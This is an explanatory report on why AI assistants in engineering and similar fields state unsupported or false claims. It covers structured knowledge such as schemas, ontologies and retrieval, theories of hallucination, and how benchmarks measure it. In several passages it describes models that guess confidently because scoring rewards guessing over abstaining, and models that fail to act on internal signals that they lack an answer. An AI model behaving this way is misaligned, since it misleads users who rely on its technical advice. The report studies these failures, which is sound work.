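# Unsupported claims in specialist AI assistants, and whether ontologies, schemas and knowledge bases reduce them

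## What are unsupported claims, ontologies and knowledge bases?

Specialist AI assistants answer questions in fields such as engineering, medicine and law. Many of them run on a large language model, a program that learns from very large collections of text to produce new text. Such a program can give a wrong temperature limit, or cite a standard that does not exist, in the same tone as a correct fact. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. One family of remedies ties the assistant's answers to structured knowledge, which ranges from a checked table of equipment to a formal description of a whole field, including rules a computer can apply.

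### How a language model answers a question

A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A user's question is a prompt, the text that the model continues. The model tends to continue it with an answer because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. No step in this process compares the finished sentence with a record of facts.

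When the prompt contains only the question, the model answers from memory, using patterns that training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers used in the calculation. If the prompt also contains a data sheet or a court judgment, the model can draw on that text, which changes the probabilities of the words in its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools, calls these two settings closed-book and open-book. When asked to date an obscure court case, a closed-book model may produce a realistic but wrong year, while an open-book model can copy the year from the case record. Having the record in the prompt makes copying more likely but does not guarantee it.

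### False and unsupported are different faults

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. An unsupported claim is one that the sources the assistant should rely on do not support, whether or not it is true. To show why the two need separate names, we use the example of a plant that wants its assistant to answer from this equipment table. The plant and its figures are invented, but the facts about rubber further down are real.

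| Item | Type | Seal material | Maximum liquid temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-101 | Centrifugal pump | EPDM | 90 °C |
| P-102 | Centrifugal pump | FKM | 120 °C |
| V-201 | Gate valve | PTFE | 150 °C |

An engineer asks about the seal on P-101 and gets this answer: "Pump P-101 has an EPDM seal and can handle liquid at up to 120 °C. EPDM, a natural rubber, swells in mineral oil. Service bulletin SB-77 gives the procedure for replacing the seal."

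Three sentences can contain five claims, which must be separated before anyone can judge them. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as "an indivisible minimal fact" about one thing or about the relation between things. A reader must also be able to judge the claim without the sentences around it, so "can handle liquid" has to be written as "Pump P-101 can handle liquid". *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, splits text in a similar way and labels each part as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neutral. The text passes only if the source supports every part.

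| Claim | In the world | Against the table |
|---|---|---|
| Pump P-101 has an EPDM seal | True | Supported |
| Pump P-101 can handle liquid at up to 120 °C | False | Contradicted (90 °C) |
| EPDM swells in mineral oil | True | No entry |
| EPDM is a natural rubber | False (it is synthetic) | No entry |
| Bulletin SB-77 gives the procedure for replacing the seal | False (no such bulletin exists) | No entry |

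Four of the five claims are unsupported, each for a different reason. The temperature contradicts the source, but it is the figure for P-102, so someone who skims the table for "120" will find it. The warning about mineral oil is true and useful, but nothing in the table supports it. The statement that EPDM is a natural rubber is false, yet a comparison with the table gives it the same label as the true warning. The bulletin is an invented entity with a realistic number, and the engineer may spend an afternoon looking for it.

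A supported claim can also be false. If a fitter replaced the EPDM seal last month and nobody updated the table, the first claim in the answer is false even though the table supports it.

Researchers studying automatic summaries drew these distinctions before chatbots were common. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain. In one example, systems summarized a news article about Zac Goldsmith, a candidate for mayor of London. One summary named a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", who does not exist. Another correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which the article does not state. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the paper's sample were wrong. *Hallucinated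 but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) instead found that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true and could serve as helpful background. The share probably depends on the system, since Maynez and colleagues found more true additions from models with prior training on large bodies of text.

Later papers define hallucination in different ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative definition, under which they are statements not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats a mismatch with the world as a separate problem of factuality. It gives the example of a model whose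 training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" to a question about the document has hallucinated, although Paris is correct.

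Magesh and colleagues define hallucination to suit lawyers, who need a citation as well as an answer. They count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. A correct statement with no citation counts as incomplete.

Even the harmless sentence about EPDM and mineral oil is classified differently under these definitions. If the equipment table is its source, the sentence is a hallucination under the 2020 definition, an incomplete answer under the lawyers' definition, and not a fault if only falsehoods count. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so two published error rates may not measure the same thing.

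### From a table to an ontology

The plant's table is a simple kind of structured knowledge, and a schema can set rules for it. A schema specifies the fields, types and permitted values that a record or an answer must have. For this table, it could require one item number, a type from a fixed list, a seal material from another list, and a temperature in whole degrees. The record "P-101, centrifugal pump, EPDM, 120 °C" meets all these requirements but is still wrong, because the schema constrains only the record's form.

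A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, admit that the exact definition remains contentious; in their own broad version the nodes of the graph represent things and the links between nodes represent relations. An ontology adds the general part: a formal description of the kinds of things in a field, the relations between them and the rules they obey. A reasoner is a program that derives what logically follows from those rules. For the plant, a very small ontology and one fact might look like this:

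- Triple: P-101 – pumps into – tank T-3.
- Domain rule: anything that pumps into something is a pump.
- Disjointness rule: nothing is both a pump and a valve.
- Inference: P-101 is a pump, and therefore not a valve.

Nobody entered the last line. The reasoner derived it, and an assistant that described P-101 as a valve would now contradict the ontology.

The domain rule draws conclusions from entries and does not reject wrong ones, though newcomers often expect it to. If a clerk enters "V-201 – pumps into – tank T-3" by mistake, the rule leads the reasoner to conclude that V-201 is a pump. The reasoner detects an error only because the graph also lists V-201 as a valve and the disjointness rule forbids the combination. Without that rule, V-201 would be classified as both a valve and a pump, with no warning. Hogan and colleagues therefore distinguish a semantic schema, which a program uses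 to infer new facts, from a validating schema, which it uses to test existing ones. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the most widely used language for inference over such graphs, and SHACL is a standard language for validation.

Unlike a typical database, OWL also does not assume that different names stand for different things. Suppose the ontology allows each pump only one destination, and the graph has P-101 pumping into both T-3 and T-5. A person would suspect a typing error, but a reasoner infers that T-3 and T-5 are two names for one tank. It reports an error only if someone adds a statement that the tanks are distinct.

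Ontologies also record conventions, and experts may disagree about them. One plant may list a pump and its motor as a single item, while another lists them as two. Neither is mistaken, but a program that applies one convention can mark an answer that follows the other as false.

A curated knowledge base is a collection of facts or records that experts in the field have selected and checked. It can be a table, a graph or a set of documents. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) distinguishes curated collections, such as the medical vocabulary system UMLS, from those that volunteers build together, such as Wikidata, and those that software extracts from web pages or running text. All of these can store facts as triples, so the format alone doesn't show that an expert has checked them.

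### What a missing fact means

The graph has no triple recording that P-101 also pumps into tank T-4. Under a closed-world reading, which many classical databases use, anything missing from the collection counts as false, so P-101 does not pump into T-4. Under an open-world reading, which OWL uses, whether it does is unknown.

Neither suits every question. If the plant has a complete piping list, "unknown" is a weaker answer about T-4 than the data supports. But if the plant records recalls only when somebody happens to hear of one, answering "no" when asked whether the maker has recalled the seal on P-101 could get someone hurt. Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, under which the owner of the data declares particular portions complete and leaves the rest open. The plant could declare its piping list complete but not its recall records.

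The same choice determines whether a program can show that bulletin SB-77 was invented. If SB-77 were missing from a complete register of bulletins, that would prove it does not exist. Its absence from the equipment table proves nothing, because that table does not list bulletins. Similarly, suppose every pump must have a temperature limit and P-104 has none on file. A validating schema reports the missing limit, but a reasoner under the open-world reading reports no error, because the limit may exist and not be in the graph yet.

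### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to turn a closed-book assistant into an open-book one. Its basic form has three steps.

1. A search program takes the user's question and looks for relevant material in a collection. It may match keywords, or it may convert texts into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and pick those closest to the question's.
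2. The system places the retrieved material in the prompt together with the question.
3. The language model writes an answer with both in view.

RAG is one method of grounding, which means tying an answer to identified evidence outside the model's memory. Developers often also instruct the model to cite the evidence and to abstain (decline to answer or state that the answer is unknown) when the retrieved material doesn't contain an answer.

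Each step can go wrong. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal tool that uses RAG, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned Luther v. Locke, a real case whose opinion was written by a different judge. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, Luther. A check that looked only for fake citations would have passed the answer, because the case exists. In the plant, the same error would be a search for P-101 that returns the row for P-102, from which the model correctly copies 120 °C.

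### Where structure can act

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?*, Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) sort the uses of knowledge graphs by whether they apply during training, inference (when the model produces an answer) or validation. From the user's side, structured knowledge can act before, while or after the assistant writes an answer.

Before the model writes an answer, developers can train it on facts from a knowledge graph or put them in the prompt. KAPING, one of the systems in Agrawal and colleagues' survey, matches the names in a question to a knowledge graph and retrieves the related triples for the model to use. In the plant example, the prompt would include the row for P-101, which makes the model more likely to give 90 °C. While the model writes, a program can restrict its output, for instance by allowing only document numbers from the plant's register,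 so that SB-77 cannot appear. A database query can also supply the temperature directly, so that the model only has to write the words around it. Afterwards, a program can compare each claim with the table or run an ontology check, which automatically tests whether the answer, or the query behind it, is consistent with the ontology.

None of this helps with the two statements about rubber as long as the plant's records contain nothing about rubber. An assistant restricted to what the table supports would drop both, and the engineer would lose a true warning about mineral oil along with the false remark about natural rubber. To keep only the true one, somebody who knows about seals has to add an entry on EPDM.

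## Why do general-purpose models give plausible but unfounded technical advice?

In the plant example, the assistant used the same calculation to produce "120 °C" and "bulletin SB-77" as it used to produce its correct statement about the seal. Researchers disagree about why this calculation yields so many plausible falsehoods. Some point to the statistics of training and how developers score models on tests, others to the design of the neural network, and others to models' difficulty in distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

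Kalai and colleagues give the statistical explanation. During pretraining, developers fit a base model to a very large body of text. During post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. Errors arise in pretraining, and the way tests are scored helps explain why many remain after post-training.

### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

To write only true statements, a model must avoid every false one that looks equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the language model as a judge. They take a set of plausible statements, each of which is either valid or an error, and build a test from it. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, all equally likely. The model accepts a statement if its own probability of writing it is above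 1/E, where E is the number of errors in the set, and otherwise rejects it. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

**error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ**

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the proportion of accepted statements in the training text and the proportion in the model's output.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of written errors as to the rate of misjudgements. If the model instead rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, those statements make up 5% of the test. About 10% of a calibrated model's output must then be statements it rejects. Valid statements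 among these can make up at most V/E of the total output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest of the 10% consists of errors.

Suppose the plausible temperature limits for a pump seal are the whole degrees from 51 to 250 °C. One value is right and 199 are wrong, so V/E is about 0.005. A model that misjudges 10% of the test items will write a wrong limit at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ. When there are only a few possible answers, V/E is too large for this inequality to be useful, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple choice. With five seal materials to choose from and no option to abstain, a model whose probabilities separate right from wrong no better than a coin toss picks a wrong material at least 80% of the time, which is the error rate of choosing at random.

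The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to increase the model's errors. The bound is informative only if δ is small, which pretraining tends to ensure. If accepted statements make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's fit to the text, so further training could easily improve the model. The argument does not depend on the type of neural network or on predicting one word at a time.

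### Facts that appear once in training

How often a model misjudges depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn unit conversions from examples because they follow a rule, but the rating of an obscure part may follow no pattern that can be learned from other parts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied such arbitrary facts in a simpler setting, with no questions and no option to say "I don't know". They assumed that each document contains at most one fact, and that the statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. Under these conditions, a calibrated model produces falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The 2025 paper calls this share the singleton rate and extends the result to questions and abstentions.

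The number of singletons can be used to estimate how much the training data missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the ratings in a large sample occur only once, then about a fifth of further ratings drawn from the same source will be for parts that the sample does not contain. When a user asks about one of those parts, a calibrated base model abstains only as often as "I don't know" appears in the training text, which is hardly ever in product literature. The model may still get the singletons themselves right, since it can memorise a figure from a single occurrence.

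Suppose the training data holds 100 million question-and-answer pairs about part ratings, each with 200 plausible values, and 20% of the pairs concern a part that appears nowhere else. The theorem subtracts three corrections from the 20%:

- 2/199, or about 1 percentage point, because each question has two valid responses (the right value and "I don't know") and 199 wrong ones;
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, or about 1.5 points when N is 100 million, for chance variation in the sample;
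- δ, for any lack of calibration.

With at least 99% probability, the base model's error rate on these ratings is therefore at least 17.5% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would err on only about 20% of these questions, so nobody could prove a much higher bound. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100 million, the correction for chance alone is 90 points, and the theorem no longer gives a useful minimum error rate. Developers in a narrow field with few documents can expect the same mechanism, but they cannot use the theorem to calculate how often their model will err.

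Two simplifying assumptions in the theorem affect the figure in practice. The first is that every value is equally likely, whereas a real temperature limit depends partly on the seal material. A model with information about the material will make guesses closer to the truth, so it will be right more often, but its errors will be harder to notice. The second is that users ask about parts in the same proportions as the training data does. Engineers probably consult an assistant more about unfamiliar parts than common ones, which would raise the error rate.

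A clause in a widely used standard is a different case, because manuals, tenders and textbooks repeat it. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false statements about facts that tend to appear several times, and they include the titles of books and articles among these facts. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, so something else must cause them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to hold much more than titles. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model of finite size must compress what it learns, and that numerical constants and rare details compress badly because they follow no pattern. Limited capacity therefore explains a false clause number in a widely used standard better than the singleton rate does.

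*Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the 2024 result, separates the claim that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods from the claim that it produces them at about the rate of missing facts. It also notes that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large relative to the number of unseen statements. The singleton rate is therefore a reason to expect a specialist assistant to make errors about obscure ratings, but a poor predictor of its error rate.

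### Why guesses survive later training

Post-training could in principle remove these guesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. A model that behaved this way would not be calibrated in their sense, but post-training already reduces calibration. GPT-4's confidence, for example, matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test more closely before reinforcement learning than after it. In a summary for OpenAI, where three of the four researchers work, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

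"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because of how developers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so developers who select models by these scores favour the ones that guess. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

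Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because it loses t/(1−t) points for an error, earns 1 for a correct answer and gets 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know 70 of the answers. The first model abstains on the remaining 30. The second guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

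| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Expected score of an answer at 60% confidence | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 70 | −140 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2.) The same model should therefore give its 60% guess about a seal when the target is 0.5 and withhold it when the target is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want such targets added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little effect while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

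"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine use right-or-wrong marking with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a scale, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. This is good evidence that models have an incentive to guess. It is less clear how much of the hallucination in current models this incentive causes, because the paper does not compare models trained with and without credit for "I don't know".

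### Does the architecture rule out abstention?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument from incentives. They describe the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, as a "coherence engine" that extends patterns of words. On their account, it places "Socrates" near "Athens" because the two words occur together in text, and it has no representation of the man or the city. Its continuations tend to be true where the training text is dense, but where the text is sparse, it fills the gap with something that fits the pattern and cannot detect that a fact is missing. It produces "I don't know" as it does any other phrase, in contexts that resemble those where the phrase occurred in training. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that no change in how models are marked, prompted or trained can make them abstain reliably, and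 that developers need a separate program with access to facts.

Much of this is compatible with the statistical account, which also predicts that models invent details where training data is sparse. The main disagreement is over whether a model has any internal signal that it lacks an answer. Without one, training could not teach it to abstain in those cases.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's experimental evidence comes from an external check, the Licensing Oracle, which compares proposed answers with a knowledge graph and blocks those it cannot confirm. In tests on questions about American rivers and about philosophers, it let no false answers through. Their earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), reports an abstention precision of 100% with the oracle, compared with 56.7% for models they had fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task). But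 a filter with a complete graph of rivers will block false answers about rivers whatever caused them, so its success doesn't show why models produce them. The weak result for fine-tuning is more relevant, though it shows only that one attempt to teach abstention failed, and other attempts might succeed.

Later experiments count against the claim that a model has no internal sign of ignorance. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no known answer, and others came with a passage or a set of documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention, such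 as "Unsure". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

The models therefore contained some information about which questions they could not answer, but often did not use it. On average they favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to typically about 5% of each network's components. Components in earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and those in later layers push towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier that reads the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did.

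Prompting can also have a large effect. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline every question they should have declined, though they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test is small and the models are old, but the result contradicts the claim that only an external check can produce dependable abstention, at least on easy cases. None of this proves the argument from incentives, since neither experiment varied the marking used in training.

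Mohsin and colleagues go further than Ackermann and Emanuilov and argue that every possible architecture must hallucinate. In their proof, they pair each model with a different question and define the true answer to that question as something other than the model's answer, so every model is wrong somewhere. Because the true answers are defined to contradict the models, the proof gives no error rate for questions about actual pumps. They also count any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

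### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that models are better at estimating their average accuracy than at identifying which answers are wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Under the confidence-target rule, this model should answer every question when the target is 0.5 and none when it is 0.75.

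Their simulation uses a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 in every 1,000 answers. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85 the model still loses about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

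If that is right, better marking can achieve only part of what Kalai and colleagues hope for. Penalising errors would make models abstain more, but they would also withhold many correct answers unless they became better at recognising their mistakes. Yona and colleagues cite an attempt to train models to confess their own faults, which worked for intentional safety violations but failed for hallucinations. They infer that a model cannot report an error it has no internal sign of. They acknowledge the objection that researchers may yet find better ways to read such signs. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier gives the objection some support, although it detects unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers to answerable ones.

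Yona and colleagues would let the model express doubt instead of choosing between a confident answer and silence. They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, and want the wording of an answer to reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting one if asked again. This would help in a case from Kalai and colleagues, who asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. A model that could detect its own inconsistency would have presented each date as a guess. But an assistant that gives the same wrong limit for pump P-101 every time, 120 °C, will still state it with confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", and see no remedy except more knowledge.

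### Conditions the user has not stated

These accounts mostly concern questions with a single right answer, but many technical questions have none until someone specifies the conditions. An engineer might ask, "Can I use an EPDM seal at 200 degrees?" Common EPDM compounds tolerate 200 °F (93 °C) in hot water, but 200 °C will ruin the seal. In mineral oil the answer is no in either unit, because EPDM swells. The limit also depends on the grade of rubber and on whether the heat is continuous. Similarly, the correct clause number in a standard can change between editions.

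Suppose that 60% of the people who type this question mean Fahrenheit and have water in the pipe, and that for the other 40% the answer is no. A model that always replies "yes" will be wrong 40% of the time, however much it knows about seals. More training data about rubber cannot lower that figure, but asking about the unit and the liquid can. Right-or-wrong marking discourages asking, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because "yes" scores 0.6 points on average and a request for clarification scores nothing. A confidence target of 0.75 would deter the guess, but "I don't know" is a poor reply from a model that knows the right answer for each case. A useful reply would ask for the missing details or give the answer for each combination of unit and liquid.

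Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such errors. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Repeating the question does not reliably expose the error either. A model that assumes water every time will give the same answer, and will therefore be rated confident under Yona and colleagues' test. Yona and colleagues do recognise that a good hedge has to identify the source of the doubt, because the user needs to respond differently to "It depends on what you meant" than to "I do not recall".

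Ordinary technical writing probably gives a model little practice in asking for missing details. Someone writing a manual knows which liquid and units a figure refers to, and may state them once, in a table heading or an introductory clause far from the figure. Such text contains many figures with no liquid or units beside them, and few questions to the reader.

A false premise causes a related error. If the engineer asks what bulletin SB-77 recommends, the question presupposes that the bulletin exists, and the most likely continuation is a recommendation. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true completion exists, and a model will rarely retract the premise, because people rarely write a sentence like that and then admit they don't know.

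Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even the leading models fail to abstain reliably when a question has a false premise, lacks context or is underspecified. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem. Those findings, and the 27% from Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments, are about questions in general, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is in engineering.

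A schema can reveal a missing condition before the model answers. If the plant's form for seal questions requires a liquid, a temperature and a unit, a program can find the empty fields and prompt the engineer to fill them in, but it will not prompt for a condition that the form omits.

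## How often does it happen, and how is it measured?

AA-Omniscience tests how often models state false facts when they answer from memory, without documents or a search tool. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The prompt instructs the model to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

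### Four grades and three measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its grading with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A second language model compares each reply with this reference answer and gives it one of four grades.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct (accurate, but not detailed enough) |
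| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted |

Three measures follow from the counts:

- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right, or if it never answers.

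The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of all its answers were wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, with 67% accuracy and an index of 43 on the same question set, which means that about 24% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 73%. The two models made almost the same number of errors, but Fable's rate was higher because it failed to answer only a third of the questions correctly, compared with five sixths for Haiku. The lowest rate on the September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model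 that must have declined nearly everything it did not know.

Scores have risen quickly. At the launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same questions. In October Artificial Analysis replaced the set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set, so a drop between the two versions does not by itself mean that a model has got worse.

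### Equal scores, different errors

The table shows results for three models on version 1.1 of the benchmark at the start of November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Fable's accuracy and net score, Carbon's hallucination rate and net score, and Argon's hallucination rate. Argon's accuracy comes from a third-party copy of the leaderboard. The remaining figures are approximate and were calculated from these using the definitions of the measures.

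| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable and Argon have the same net score, but an engineer would find them very different to use. Fable gives a definite answer to about 90 questions in 100, and roughly a quarter of those answers are wrong. Argon gives a definite answer to about 50, and roughly one in 23 is wrong. Fable therefore gives about 20 more correct answers than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones, which cancel out in the net score.

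It is an even trade only if an error does exactly as much harm as a correct answer does good. Jackson and colleagues considered a smaller penalty of half a point, partly because a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth at the launch. A penalty of three points corresponds to the 75% confidence target described earlier. If the answers stay the same, the ranking changes with the penalty:

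| Penalty per error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 42 |

Fable might have guessed less if the prompt had stated the penalty, so the last row may be unfair to it. Someone who will check every figure against a data sheet can still reasonably prefer Fable, but someone who will set a relief valve from the answer should not.

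Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking that developers compete on. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of a model's index score, and the share of failures that are not hallucinations makes up 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and declines to answer the rest, one more guess raises its score on average only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If only accuracy counted, any guess with a chance of being right would raise the score on average.

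### How far the figures apply to engineering

AA-Omniscience groups engineering with science and mathematics in a single domain, and Artificial Analysis presents each domain's results on a colour scale from the worst model to the best. The chart therefore helps readers choose a model but does not give an error rate for engineering questions. A model's rank in this domain can differ from its overall rank. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, but Grok 4 led in science, engineering and mathematics, and Grok 4 Fast came seventh in that domain but sixteenth overall.

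The overall figures also don't measure how often a model errs on the questions engineers normally ask. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They had GPT-5 write them from authoritative sources, then tested them on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. A model that is wrong on 22% of these questions is probably wrong less often about common materials and widely used standards, but it may be wrong more often about a particular plant's parts list, which no public source contains.

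The test also leaves out ambiguous questions, which are one of the main sources of bad technical advice. Jackson and colleagues removed or rewrote them, including one about how much the Bingham Canyon copper mine would produce at a given copper price. This makes the grading fairer, since each remaining question has one right answer. But a model can do well on AA-Omniscience and still answer that EPDM is fine at 200 degrees when an engineer hasn't specified Celsius or Fahrenheit.

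### Tests that supply a source

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard for which models must summarise documents using only what those documents contain. A program trained for the purpose judges whether each document supports its summary. It therefore counts a true addition, such as the remark about EPDM and mineral oil, as a hallucination, but passes an error copied from an outdated table. AA-Omniscience would mark the addition as correct and the copied error as wrong.

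FACTS, a group of four tests from Google DeepMind (2025), covers both situations. In the Parametric test, the model answers from memory; in Search, it can use a search engine; in Grounding, it answers from a supplied document; and in Multimodal, it answers questions about images. The FACTS score is the average of the four scores.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, got very different results on these tests:

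| Test | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, original set | 88% hallucination rate | Wrong answers among those not fully correct |
| FACTS | 68.8% score | Average accuracy over four tests |
| Vectara | 13.6% hallucination rate | Summaries with unsupported content |

Much of the gap comes from the denominators. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so its 88% applies only to the other 47%, and it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. That is still three times Vectara's figure, because copying from a document is easier than recalling an obscure fact. The difficulty of the questions matters too. On FACTS Parametric, where the model also answers from memory, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly. Those questions resemble trivia and have answers in Wikipedia, while AA-Omniscience covers specialist facts.

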